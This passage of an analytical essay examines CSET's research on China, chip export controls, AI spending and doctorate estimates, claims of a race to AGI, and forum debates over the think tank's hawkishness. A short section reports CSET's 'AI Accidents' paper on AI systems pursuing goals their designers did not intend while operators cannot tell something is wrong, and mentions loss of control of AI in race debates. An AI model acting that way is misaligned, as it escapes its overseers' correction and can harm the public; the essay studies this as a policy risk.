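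He also argued that all the countries that made a piece of equipment should control it together, and only while China could not make its own. Otherwise Chinese factories would buy from someone else. Once the allies had agreed, they should normally refuse licences to Chinese factories, because deciding case by case had usually ended in approval.

Critics are therefore wrong to read these reports as a case for cutting China off from AI chips. But Flynn and Khan both saw equipment controls as a way to make later chip controls more effective. Keeping China dependent on imports gives a supplier leverage only if the supplier might one day refuse to sell. CSET's staff wanted to use that leverage selectively, but a government that had it could use it more broadly.

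### Military power, human rights and the danger of a race

CSET's authors gave several reasons for wanting this leverage. The newest chips help design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, break codes and run military AI. They also power surveillance, and Flynn hoped that depending on democracies for chips would constrain how China developed and used AI. A third reason was to keep democracies ahead in AI for its own sake. Matheny wrote of "substantial risks to national and global security" if democratic nations lost their lead in AI, and Flynn repeated the point almost word for word.

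This is the competition narrative, and CSET's semiconductor reports plainly contain it. But Matheny, Flynn and Khan did not argue that the first country to build AGI would gain lasting dominance. The policy they proposed would make little sense to someone who believed that, because it would have let private Chinese companies keep buying the best AI chips for commercial work, and a developer of AGI would need those same chips.

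In his 2021 report, Khan also gave safety as a reason for controlling chips. In a one-page proposal on AI governance, he suggested that the United States and its allies track who was buying large numbers of advanced AI chips. They could then withhold chips from anyone developing AI so unsafely or unethically that it might set off a "race to the bottom" on safety. He suggested the same checks for large purchases of cloud computing, since a Chinese company could otherwise rent chips it was not allowed to buy. His concern about unsafe AI is close to Open Philanthropy's own.

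Khan wrote that China might start arms races if it could make the best chips, and that controls could prevent this. He did not discuss whether the controls might themselves provoke a race. A section of his paper covered China's likely responses. China might restrict exports of rare earths, spend more on its own industry, steal more technology or penalise foreign companies. Rare earths are metals used in chipmaking, and the United States got 80% of its imports of them from China. Khan thought drastic action unlikely, because it would hurt China's economy. To lower the risk, he advised using the controls only for security and human rights, and offering China milder ones if it ended its chip subsidies.

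All of these are economic responses, or attempts to catch up in chips. Khan did not consider that Chinese leaders might see the controls as proof that they were in an AI race and therefore put speed ahead of safety. This omission is more significant than the same omission in Open Philanthropy's grant write-up, because a section on how China might respond was the natural place to raise the danger.

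Imbrie and colleagues came closer to discussing it. They described a trade-off between safety and speed, in which countries seeking an advantage rush to deploy untested or unsafe AI systems. To reduce that danger, they suggested that experts from the United States, China and Europe agree on standards for reliable AI, and that countries jointly summarise research on AI safety. They attributed the danger to rivalry over AI in general and did not blame export controls.

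Their survey of allied governments also suggested that talk of winning made cooperation harder. Fifteen officials from 11 countries and the European Union responded. Asked what made it hard to work with the United States on AI, some mentioned the American desire to "win" against China. The sample is tiny, but CSET knew of this answer by February 2020, because it appeared in the same report that recommended exploiting chokepoints.

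Khan (2021) argued for both competition and cooperation in *Testimony before the United States Senate Committee on Foreign Relations*, delivered on 17 March 2021 at a hearing on strategic competition with China. He asked the United States to agree with allies on tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. He also wanted strict controls on exports to human-rights abusers, such as Chinese companies that use AI for surveillance, but did not ask for a general ban on selling chips to China. He warned that AI systems are fragile and prone to error, and said the United States should look for ways to work with competitors, including China, to "build confidence and avoid races to the bottom".

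Khan's statement is good evidence that CSET argued for cooperation to Congress as well as in its reports. But most of the statement was about how to stay ahead, and only one sentence called for working with China. His requests on competition were also easier to act on. He named a bill for senators to fund and a type of equipment to control, but he proposed no programme, budget or first step for cooperation with China.

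### Doubts about chip bans

The rules Washington adopted in October 2022 went further than CSET's reports had recommended. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence*, they limit China's ability to buy or make certain advanced chips. CNAS (2023) objected that the ban covered every buyer in China, even for harmless commercial work, and warned that such broad restrictions could damage American firms' dominance of the market. Khan had given much the same reason for keeping chip controls narrow. He had also wanted controls on Chinese AI firms' use of cloud computing, but the Congressional Research Service found none in the rules.

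The American ban also covered chips made abroad, by the method Washington had used against Huawei in 2020. Khan had described this method in a 2021 report and called it the simplest and most powerful way to control AI chips. He preferred agreement among the countries that make the chips, and advised the United States to use this method sparingly, for major security risks on which allies would not cooperate. His report gave officials a practical guide to the method, which they later used much more widely than he recommended.

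CSET researchers kept questioning chip controls after the government adopted them. In 2024, CSET's Hanna Dohmen and Jacob Feldgoise wrote a *Foreign Affairs* article on the limits of the chip ban with Charles Kupchan, a Georgetown professor.

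## CSET's research on Chinese AI, talent and AI accidents

In its chip reports, CSET assumed that China was a competitor and examined how to slow it down. Much of the centre's other research measures how much the Chinese government spends on AI, how many scientists it trains and what its armed forces buy. Some of these measurements made China look weaker than many people in Washington believed, and others made it look stronger. CSET has also studied how AI systems fail and how rivals can reassure each other.

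### Two corrections to exaggerated fears

In 2018 a US Air Force general, VeraLinn Jamieson, estimated that China had spent $12 billion on AI systems in 2017 and would spend at least $70 billion by 2020. Commentators compared the $70 billion figure with the roughly $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to put into AI research. In its first year, CSET examined the claim in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold 2019), which built an estimate from China's published accounts.

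The Chinese Ministry of Finance reported $63.3 billion of government spending on research and development in 2018, but it did not say how much went to AI. Acharya and Arnold therefore looked at two programmes that describe their projects. For basic research, they searched the grants of China's main science foundation and found that AI accounted for about 1% to 3% of the money. For applied research and product development, they estimated AI's share at 3% to 10%, using official calls for proposals covering 594 projects. Of these, 22 concerned AI by a strict definition and 85 by a generous one that included robotics and "smart" systems.

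Their figure for military research was much rougher. The ministry's accounts included $44.8 billion of science spending that it did not explain. As an upper limit, the authors supposed that all of this was military and that about 60% of it paid for research. They then assumed that AI received between 1% and 10%. Adding basic, applied and military research gives:

Low: $0.09 billion + $1.6 billion + $0.3 billion = about $2.0 billion

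High: $0.29 billion + $5.4 billion + $2.7 billion = about $8.4 billion

Acharya and Arnold had very low confidence in these totals and asked readers to take only the order of magnitude from them. They were much surer that China was not spending tens of billions. This is supported by the fact that $70 billion is more than the Chinese government reported spending on research in all fields combined. They also pointed out that Jamieson had not limited her figure to research or to government money, so they were correcting the way people used it more than the figure itself. They thought China's government was probably not dramatically outspending America's. The press understood the message, and the South China Morning Post ran the headline *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought*.

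The other correction came in June 2023, when Congress was considering rules for AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI had just warned senators that regulation could slow American companies and let China move faster. *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023), published in *Foreign Affairs*, replied that such fears were overblown. Of the three, only Toner worked at CSET.

They began with the quality of China's large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Chinese researchers had told them that these models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. One much-praised Chinese model, WuDao 2.0, had ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3. Parameters are the numbers that determine how a model processes information. But WuDao combined several models, which inflated the count, and a larger count does not by itself make a better system. They also found 17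 Chinese models trained on Nvidia chips and only three trained on Chinese chips.

Chinese developers faced political limits too. One chief executive joked that Chinese models could not count to ten, because eight and nine might recall the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. Draft rules would have made developers verify the accuracy of their training data, which is very hard with text collected from the web. American lawmakers were therefore regulating from a position of strength. Toner and her co-authors compared the fear of China to the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American officials based policy on Soviet advantages that did not exist.

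This article is the best evidence that someone at CSET used knowledge of China to argue against racing. It directly disputes the idea that America must avoid safety rules to win. But it accepts the competition itself, agreeing that crippling American AI companies while Chinese ones flourished would be bad for the United States and arguing that this was not about to happen. That argument gets weaker as China catches up, and by early 2025 the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek had persuaded others at CSET that the gap was narrower than people imagined. The points about censorship and Chinese regulation hold up better because they do not depend on the size of the gap.

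### Counting doctorates and military contracts

In the August 2021 CSET paper *China is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth*, Zwetsloot, Corrigan and colleagues projected that Chinese universities would award more than 77,000 STEM doctorates a year by 2025, compared with about 40,000 in the United States.

CSET projected the number of Chinese doctorates from the number of students entering doctoral programmes in these fields. In recent years, about 93 people had graduated for every 100 who entered six years earlier. In 2019, 83,134 students entered, which gives roughly 77,000 graduates in 2025. The United States does not publish the number of entrants, so CSET assumed that American doctorates would grow by 2.85% a year, the recent growth rate of enrolments.

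The size of China's lead depends heavily on which subjects count:

| Fields included | United States, 2025 | China, 2025 | China's projected lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, engineering and health | 39,959 | 77,179 | 93% |
| Science and engineering without health | 35,622 | 59,053 | 66% |
| Science and engineering with social sciences | 49,538 | 61,326 | 24% |

Zwetsloot and colleagues published all three comparisons and put the first in their summary. America was still slightly ahead in 2019 by the last measure. They argued that quality was also rising, because about 45% of Chinese doctorates came from the country's most elite universities. But they cited studies suggesting that most Chinese graduates went into jobs involving little or no research.

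Later figures suggest that CSET's researchers were right that China was pulling ahead in science and engineering doctorates. AAU, an association of American research universities, reports that China awarded about 53,000 in 2022, compared with 45,000 in the United States in 2023. CSET's researchers also wrote that the gap "could undermine U.S. long-term economic and national security", and Axios' *China's STEM Ph.D. push* (2021) put that sentence near the top of its story. The data show that China trains more scientists, but not that this harms Americans, who can also benefit from discoveries made in China.

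Two months later, CSET published *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), a study of what China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), were buying. The researchers started with 66,207 procurement notices from 2020, of which 18,354 were public records of equipment contracts. They searched these for 14 keywords, such as "intelligent" and "unmanned", and got 523 results. They discarded 180 that had no clear connection to AI, such as automatic drilling equipment, leaving 343 contracts, or 1.9% of the 18,354 public records.

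They then estimated spending by applying that percentage to the PLA's equipment budget:

41% of the $209 billion defence budget = about $86 billion for equipment

1.9% of $86 billion = about $1.6 billion a year on AI

CSET's researchers called this a floor, because it leaves out secret projects and most research. But the floor may be too high, because the calculation treats AI's 1.9% share of the number of contracts as its share of the money. The AI contracts were small, averaging $240,000. If other equipment contracts were usually larger, AI's share of the budget was below 1.9%. The AI contracts with a published price were worth about $49 million in total.

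In their 2021 report, Fedasiuk and colleagues took their upper limit of $2.7 billion from the figure for military research in Acharya and Arnold's 2019 CSET study. Acharya and Arnold had asked readers not to cite that figure on its own. Fedasiuk and colleagues gave a range of $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion and judged that China's military was probably spending about as much on AI as the US military.

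That judgement also depends on what counts as AI. The American estimates in the report are $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion for AI, plus $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. China is ahead if only the first range counts. But 35% of the Chinese contracts were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, so it is fairer to include both American ranges, which total $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion and put the United States ahead.

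*Harnessed Lightning* also found that AI was a small part of Chinese military purchasing and that some PLA officers had serious reservations about weapons that choose their own targets. The press paid more attention to the comparison with America than to these less alarming findings. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese military may have edge over US artificial intelligence* wrongly reported that only 22 of the PLA's 273 AI suppliers were free of American trade restrictions. CSET had found that only 8%, or about 22, were subject to them. The correct figure was more useful to anyone who wanted tighter export controls, because it meant that more than 90% of the known suppliers were not restricted.

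CSET returned to the subject in September 2025 with a larger sample. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) studied 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024. "Military-civil fusion" is Beijing's policy of getting civilian companies and universities to help the armed forces. The researchers sorted the notices with keywords and a language model, and a person decided the cases where the two disagreed.

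They found 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts. Nearly three quarters were "nontraditional vendors", companies that reported no state ownership, and most of these were founded after 2010. The nontraditional vendors together won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. But 11 of the 15 most successful bidders were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties.

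The 2,090 notices that gave a price totaled $535.5 million over two years, a small sum compared with China's military spending of several hundred billion dollars a year. The number of notices rose from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. This is a 20% increase, though the authors reported it as 16%. They warned that the sample left out classified purchases and could not represent all PLA purchasing, and that it was unclear whether Beijing's policy had caused the pattern.

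They were less careful when writing for a wider audience. The report counted carefully and concluded that Beijing's efforts "may be yielding results", but two of them wrote in *Foreign Policy* the next month that their data "leaves little doubt" that military-civil fusion had become a reality. Within weeks, Defense One (2025) also presented the study in more alarming terms. It said that such partnerships made it harder for the United States to track new Chinese weapons, and compared the dual-use technology to the fishing boats that American officials describe as China's "maritime militia".

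### The claim that China is racing to AGI

CSET's strongest language about China comes from a team led by William Hannas, a former CIA analyst. The team reads Chinese policy papers, scientific articles and speeches for signs of work on AGI. *China's Cognitive AI Research*, an early CSET study of papers from 2018 to 2022, concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI "are genuine and must be taken seriously".

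Three reports followed in 2025. In January, *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined Chinese doubts that chatbot technology could lead to general intelligence. In May, *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) described a test of another approach. Two groups of researchers were putting AI into the factories, businesses and public services of Wuhan, a large inland city, and hoped it would become more general by learning from a real environment. One group was also building a "social simulator", a virtual society that its developers said would contain millions of people, to help officials predict how the public would respond to their decisions.

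Hannas and his co-authors wrote that DeepSeek's success confirmed that China and the United States "are in a race to build" AGI. This goes well beyond the competition narrative in CSET's chip reports. They present half of the race-to-AGI narrative as fact, but their report's summary does not include the other half, that the winner will gain lasting dominance.

*China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, December 2025) documents two and a half years of official support for "embodied" AI, which learns by acting through robots, vehicles or simulated bodies. A Chinese standards document from October 2024 describes AGI as the final stage of the technology's development. The premier included embodied AI in the government's 2025 work report. Beijing's city government plans to deploy about 10,000 embodied robots and build an industry worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion).

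These documents are good evidence that Chinese scientists want to build AGI and that officials support some of their work, but weaker evidence of a race. In a race, rivals speed up because of each other, whereas most of the policies on the list would make sense for a country that only wanted more robots in its factories. The word "general" is also weak evidence, because the immediate aim of the Wuhan General Artificial Intelligence Platform was to bring AI into local industry and science. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, puts economic growth and military power first among the benefits that Beijing sees in embodied AI, and adds AGI only as a possibility. Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, disagrees with the Hannas team outright and argues that American companies are racing while China pursues long-term development.

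In its December report, the Hannas team recommended that America and its allies monitor Chinese progress more closely, test Chinese claims and look beyond large language models. The team did not ask for fewer safety rules. Better monitoring could even prevent a panic if it showed that China was doing less than people feared. Hannas was more urgent in a Newsweek interview about the Wuhan report, saying "We need to work quickly and smartly" (quoted in CSET's *China's Next Level AI Could Overtake US*).

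CSET's researchers do not share one view of China. A year after Toner called Chinese strength in AI an illusion, her colleague Huey-Meei Chang told The Diplomat that China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 had a "plausible, even probable" chance of success (Kuo, 2024, *China's Bid to Lead the World in AI*).

### Foreign students as an American advantage

CSET's work on talent supported a more open immigration policy. Zwetsloot and colleagues, who warned about China's lead in doctorates, noted in the same paper that foreign students earned about 42% of American doctorates in these fields between 2010 and 2019, and that at least 75% of such graduates had historically stayed in the country for ten years or more. They called the country's ability to attract people a key strategic advantage and worried that immigration delays would erode it.

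The projections put the number of American doctorates in 2025 at 39,959, with about 16,700 going to foreign students. If three quarters of those students stayed, the country would gain some 12,500 scientists, over half as many as the 23,256 it would train from its own population. China would still be training more than twice as many people as the United States kept, but the gap would be much wider if the foreign graduates left.

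Zwetsloot and colleagues argued for letting foreign students in, including Chinese ones, at a time when many politicians saw them mainly as potential spies. They mentioned security risks briefly and gave more space to the benefits. In 2025, McFaul and colleagues similarly warned that blanket bans on working with Chinese universities could damage American science.

Both papers justify openness by its value to the United States. That was probably the best way to persuade officials who cared about national strength, but it makes openness conditional. If more Chinese graduates began going home, the same reasoning would support keeping them out. One CSET paper describes the movement of scientists as America's great advantage, but in the Wuhan report Hannas and colleagues present it as how China obtained American expertise. They point out that the two leading figures at one of the city's AI institutes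 had long careers at American universities and received many grants from defence-related US agencies.

The case for foreign students does not include the argument that scientists who work together across borders might trust each other more or solve safety problems sooner. A funder worried about AI accidents would have had good reason to want that argument included.

### Accidents, signals and AI that builds AI

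Open Philanthropy had hoped that CSET would make security officials think about accidents. The centre's most direct attempt was *AI Accidents: An Emerging Threat*, which Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner published in July 2021. They described realistic ways AI could unintentionally cause serious harm. A system may meet conditions its training did not prepare it for, or pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Its operators may be unable to tell that something is going wrong. Arnold and Toner wanted the US government to collect reports of accidents and near misses, fund safety research, develop standards and tests, and work with other countries to reduce the risk.

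*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Toner, asked how rivals in a race could believe each other's promises to wait. It looked for costly signals, which are promises or actions that would hurt the sender if it did not follow through. A government that publicly commits to human control of certain weapons, for example, risks embarrassment if it breaks its word, so rivals have some reason to believe it. Applying the idea to companies, the paper praised Anthropic for holding back an early version of its chatbot and giving up a chance to be first. It contrasted this with the rush that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT. Toner was on OpenAI's board when the paper made this criticism.

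In the summer of 2025, CSET held a private workshop on automating AI research, meaning the use of AI systems to do the work that produces better AI systems. The workshop led to the paper *When AI Builds AI*. In its 2025 annual report, CSET describes strong disagreement among the experts, some unexpected agreement, and a list of data that would help settle the rest. Toner wrote in the same report that people in the AI industry discussed the subject constantly, while policymakers hardly discussed it. Open Philanthropy had funded CSET to bring this kind of risk to the attention of policymakers in Washington.

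Some of CSET's research on the Chinese military now includes advice on avoiding accidents. *China's Military AI Wish List*, which CSET published in 2026, recommends that Washington prepare to counter Chinese AI systems that help commanders make decisions. It also recommends talks with Beijing about using such systems responsibly, to lower the chance of miscalculation and escalation. Its authors think binding commitments are unlikely but hope the two sides can agree on minimum technical standards.

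CSET staff have opposed the deregulation that often accompanies talk of a race. In 2025, when Congress considered barring states from regulating AI, three CSET analysts argued in The Hill that a ban would stifle American innovation and could endanger national security. As with foreign students, they defended a policy that safety advocates would welcome by saying it would make America stronger.

### A trial coding of nine publications

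The table below applies three questions to nine works that deal with China. The answers reflect each work's summary and main argument, so a remark deep inside a long report could change a "no". "Gaining" means the authors describe China as improving but not as close or ahead. "Implied" means they treat American advantage as the goal without directly recommending that the United States preserve its lead.

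| Publication | Is China close or ahead? | Preserve an American lead? | Names accident or race risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acharya and Arnold, 2019 | No | No | No |
| Khan's plan for chip controls, 2021 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Zwetsloot and colleagues, 2021 | Ahead | Implied | No |
| Fedasiuk and colleagues, 2021 | Close | Implied | Briefly |
| Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023 | No | No | Yes |
| Hannas and colleagues on Wuhan, 2025 | Close | Implied | No |
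| McFaul and colleagues, 2025 | Gaining | Yes | No |
| Hannas and colleagues on embodied AI, 2025 | Gaining | Implied | No |
| *China's Military AI Wish List*, 2026 | Gaining | Implied | Yes |

Only three of the nine papers present China as close or ahead, so CSET did not simply exaggerate Chinese strength. Seven support an American lead or take it for granted, which fits the competition narrative. Four mention the danger of accidents or racing, one of them only in passing.

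These counts are illustrative, not a finding about CSET as a whole. Two works openly recommend preserving an American lead, and the other five count only if the reader accepts that they imply it. The counts depend just as much on which works are included. Adding *AI Accidents* and *Decoding Intentions*, which both name the risks in the last column, would raise that column's count from four of nine to six of eleven, a majority.

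A proper content analysis would start from a full list of CSET's publications and code all of them or a random sample. In a random sample of 100, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, while no meaningful margin can be calculated for a hand-picked group of nine. At least two people would need to code each work separately, using written rules and without knowing what the researchers hoped to show.

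The researchers would then report how much more often the coders agreed than they would by chance. Suppose two coders agree on 80% of the works and would agree on 50% by guessing. The usual measure, Cohen's kappa, is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.6, which most researchers consider moderate to good. CSET's experience suggests that this level of agreement would be hard to reach. When Fedasiuk and colleagues used an AI tool to check how they had sorted military contracts by purpose, its labels matched theirs only half the time at first and 62% of the time after they revised some labels.

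The study would also need reports from other think tanks for comparison, since a strong interest in American advantage may be normal in Washington. It should give more weight to works that officials read. A warning about accidents in one paper does little to balance a claim about Chinese power in another if different people read them. This could be a problem, since five of the nine works on China in the small table do not draw the reader's attention to the danger of accidents or racing.

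### How CSET presents itself now

CSET's annual report for 2025 is partly a fundraising document, so it shows what the centre thinks will impress donors and officials. In April 2025 CSET held its first spring symposium, "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition". The main speaker was Alan Estevez, a former Under Secretary of Commerce, who later joined the centre's new advisory board. In October it held a conference called "China's AI Leap", based partly on the study of military contracts. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, gave the keynote.

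Inviting Moolenaar was a sensible way to reach the people who write China policy, and does not mean CSET agrees with him. But the title was more dramatic than the study's findings, which showed many small contracts and a defence industry still led by its traditional suppliers. According to CSET, the study also informed congressional oversight of advanced chip exports to China.

The descriptions of the research teams have a similar emphasis, and five of the seven mention China or Chinese organisations. The AI governance team takes credit for work on protecting American advantages over China and plans to examine how good governance can make democracies more competitive. Hannas's team takes credit for "raising the banner about China's aggressive pursuit of artificial general intelligence". The governance team also published analysis of how AI causes harm, and the biotechnology team studied risky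 biological research. CSET still works on accidents, Open Philanthropy's original concern, but they get much less space than competition with China.

Toner may change that balance. She was still interim executive director when the report came out in early 2026. In her letter to supporters, she described the Chinese military study first among the year's research, followed by the workshop on automated AI research. Her four priorities for 2026 were to do more work on the American and Chinese technology industries, continue studying how the United States can use AI responsibly for national security, build a new tool for tracking scientific research, and expand CSET's work on the security and governance of the most advanced AI.

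## What participants and critics say about CSET's stance on China

People who worked at CSET, knew its staff or opposed its policies can describe motives and private opinions that don't appear in its publications. Their accounts conflict, and much of what they report is second-hand.

### A dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum

The most direct argument about CSET took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, beginning on 19 November 2024 with a short post by Ben West in the running thread *Ben_West's Quick takes*. West used to find it a bit silly to avoid discussing the power of AI for fear of starting an arms race, thinking defence leaders would never listen to people on a charity forum, but now they seemed to be listening. West's example was *Situational Awareness*, an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wanted the United States to build superintelligence before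 China. A congressional commission had just proposed a government programme to acquire AGI, and several commenters assumed that Aschenbrenner had influenced it. David Mathers asked for evidence, searched the commission's report and did not find Aschenbrenner's name.

Michael Dickens replied that the commission had ignored the movement's main view, which was that arms races are bad and that losing control of AI is the bigger danger. Oliver Habryka, who runs the related site LessWrong, doubted that people working on policy shared this view. He had heard that much of the policy world around Open Philanthropy had been hawkish for years, and that several of its leaders basically agreed with Aschenbrenner about China. He called this a rumour with 50/50 odds of being true. He asked Muehlhauser, Matheny and Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, to state their positions, but none did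 in the thread. He gave 80% odds to a report that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had long been hawkish and had justified the company's work on more powerful AI by the need to beat China.

A commenter known only as Dicentra remembered CSET as "very anti-escalatory towards China". Dicentra said that the centre did substantial early research showing that Chinese AI was less advanced than Washington believed, and that effective altruists took part because they thought false fears were making an arms race more likely. Dicentra added that some of the same people supported export controls, which had a more ambiguous effect.

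Habryka answered that the controls were "a pretty central example of hawkishness towards China" and a reasonable precursor to the commission's proposal. He wrote that nobody likes an arms race between equals, so the real choice was between quickly establishing overwhelming dominance and trying to negotiate. He thought many people had favoured dominance, though he acknowledged Toner's efforts to dispel hawkish views. Dicentra conceded that the work on export controls was less anti-escalatory than the rest. Dicentra wrote that some of its supporters wanted dominance over China, but not through heavy investment in AI, and that they liked the controls partly because these set China back without bringing the United States closer to AGI.

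By the end, Dicentra and Habryka disagreed more about what to call CSET's actions than about the actions themselves. Someone worried mainly about the speed of AI development can see chip controls as helpful, because they slow one competitor without directly speeding up the other, while someone worried mainly about relations between the two governments will see them as a hostile act. "Hawkish" covers both the aim of staying ahead and the willingness to hurt a rival to do it, and CSET's semiconductor reports contain both. But both commenters wrote as if export controls were a single policy. The controls proposed in CSET's early reports would have let most Chinese companies keep buying AI chips, and the 2022 rules did not.

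Neither Dicentra nor Habryka is a strong witness, because Dicentra did not mention any connection to CSET and Habryka did not name the people he had heard from. The publications support Dicentra's memory only in part. Acharya and Arnold's study of Chinese spending fits that memory well, and it came out in 2019, while Matheny was director. But the best-known criticism of exaggerated fears, by Toner, Xiao and Ding, appeared more than two years after Matheny left. Habryka was right that keeping democracies ahead was a major purpose of the chip reports, but he did not mention the concerns about weapons and surveillance in those reports.

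Dickens also searched the commission's witness list for groups close to effective altruism and found only CSET, with two statements. He skimmed them and thought neither was clearly for or against an arms race, though the tone of both seemed vaguely in favour.

### The forum's reaction when the controls came

Another commenter, AGB, thought the movement had changed its position. AGB remembered "we need to beat China" as the mainstream view just before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, though West did not. AGB quoted an August 2022 essay in which the blogger Scott Alexander asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048.

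In an older thread, *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*, Stephen Clare (writing as poppinfresh, 2022) asked what the US chip controls would mean for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse. He posted it on 14 October 2022, a week after the US announced the controls and about six weeks before ChatGPT's release. He did not know whether the controls would delay Chinese AI by years or decades, or whether they would lead China to build an independent industry. He thought that cutting trade might make war more likely by giving both countries less to lose from it, but that if war is most likely when one power overtakes another, delaying that moment could make it less likely. He also wondered whether the dispute would make it harder to cooperate on pandemics and climate change, and was surprised that so few people were discussing this.

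The replies varied widely. Wei Dai admired the controls' careful design. The commenter aogara expected them to slow Chinese AI by a few years, but also to raise the chance of war and deprive the United States of leverage it might later need to demand safety standards. Geoffrey Miller, who had taught online classes at a Chinese university, thought the controls would signal to Beijing that it was in an arms race and encourage it to invest more. Charles He doubted that the administration was thinking about transformative AI at all.

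The sharpest exchange was over whether China cared about these risks. When aogara wrote that it more or less did not, a user called ofer asked for evidence. In response, aogara conceded that the answer was unclear, but still preferred that American companies reach AGI first because OpenAI and DeepMind had invested in safety. In the same reply, aogara said they knew of no major Chinese group that professed to care about existential risk from AI. Then ofer pointed to principles that a Beijing research institute had published in 2019, which called for avoiding a "malicious AI race" and for research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence.

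This thread does not support AGB's memory of a mainstream view. Its few commenters are a poor sample of the movement, but they wrote at the time, before they knew how the controls would turn out. In the same thread, aogara described CSET and CNAS as the leading think tanks that explicitly cared about existential risk from AI.

### Do Washington careers explain the hawkishness?

Habryka had a tentative explanation for the gap between the forum and the policy world. He thought people mostly became hawkish after spending time in Washington, where it is damaging to seem soft on China and especially hard to argue both that AI will be enormously powerful and that there is no urgent need to build it before China does.

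The best test of this idea is a survey by Cerny and Truex, reported in *Under Pressure* (2024). In 2023 they emailed 7,841 people affiliated with 102 think tanks and similar organisations, and 495 completed the survey. Half, chosen at random, first had to give the researchers their names, while the others stayed anonymous. If people exaggerate their hawkishness to protect their reputations, the named group should give more hawkish answers.

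On the whole it did not. But 108 respondents, about 22%, said that they or their colleagues had felt social pressure to express certain views on China. Among these, the named respondents were more inclined to call China an enemy and to want it contained, by roughly a quarter to half a point on a five-point scale. Sixty of the 75 examples respondents gave described pressure to be tougher. People with the least confrontational views reported pressure about twice as often as those with the most confrontational views.

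The result for the 108 is suggestive but fragile, because Cerny and Truex had not planned that comparison in advance and asked about pressure at the end of the survey. Having to give a name may have changed who was willing to admit feeling pressure, which would make the named and anonymous members of the group less comparable. The lack of an overall effect is also weak evidence against Habryka, because giving a name that only two academics will see is much less risky than making a statement to Congress.

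In their 55 interviews, Cerny and Truex also found a subtler habit, which they call discourse mirroring. People present their opinions in the prevailing language of threat, rather than hiding them, so that officials will listen. The Wire China's *America's foreign policy hands talk tough on China* (2025) described the unwritten rules, which include avoiding words like "cooperation". Interviewees who hoped to work in government were the most careful, and CSET's goals included preparing people for such jobs. CSET's researchers may have been mirroring in this way when they defended foreign students and state AI laws by saying that both made America stronger.

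They may also have been sincere. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as losing control of AI can favour racing without any pressure from colleagues, and Habryka himself said that many policy people believed the two were comparable. Suppose racing raises the chance of losing control by 5 percentage points. If an AI loyal to Beijing would be equally bad, racing is worthwhile when it cuts the chance of that outcome by more than 5 points. If it would be only a tenth as bad, the cut would have to exceed 50 points. Dickens thought it would be much less bad than losing control, since China's values presumably include people being alive and mostly happy.

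To confirm Habryka's explanation for CSET, someone would need drafts, emails or private memos in which its staff took a softer line than they did in public. Evidence that staff changed their positions after moving to Washington would also help. Matheny is a poor test of this because he had already spent years in American intelligence when he recommended equipment controls in CSET's first month. Flynn is a better test because he came to CSET from an AI governance centre at Oxford. If he had opposed such controls there and then supported them in his CSET paper, that would be evidence for Habryka's explanation, but nobody in the thread made the comparison.

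Another test of this explanation is whether positions soften when the pressure eases. Responsible Statecraft reports that China's favourability in Gallup polls rose by 19 points between 2023 and 2026. CSET's language had not obviously softened by 2025, when the center held events on winning the technology competition and on "China's AI Leap". This counts slightly against the explanation, but the opinions that matter most to a think tank are those of officials and members of Congress, who may not have changed their minds along with the public.

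Even if the explanation is right, it does little to clear CSET of strengthening the competition narrative, because officials read the published reports without knowing the researchers' private doubts. Cerny and Truex suggest that when many people talk tougher than they feel, everyone overestimates support for confrontation. A researcher who describes China as a threat so that officials will consider a moderate proposal adds to that impression.

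### How Toner and Schneider remember it

Toner is the best-placed witness to have spoken publicly, since she has been at CSET from the start. She told ChinaTalk host Jordan Schneider in a 2025 interview, *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, that she came from the AI safety community but most of her team was not "AGI-pilled" (convinced that AGI is coming soon and will change everything). She said CSET was hiring someone to work on the most advanced AI, and she hoped to do more on the subject.

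Her remark makes it hard to believe that CSET as a whole set out to promote a race to AGI, although Hannas's team does say such a race is under way. It also weakens the common defence that the grants brought people worried about AI catastrophe into government. If most of the staff did not share that worry, many of those who left for government jobs probably did not either. But she was describing her team in 2025, and the early staff may have thought differently.

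When Schneider asked about dialogue with China, Toner said people in AI safety often wonder why the US and China are not discussing how to avoid a race to superintelligence. She said the two countries do not agree on what the problem is or what their interests are. At a recent meeting at Chatham House, a London think tank, even the Chinese organisers were divided over whether to discuss only superintelligence or economic development as well. This reasonably explains the lack of talks, but it leaves open whether American export controls made agreement harder.

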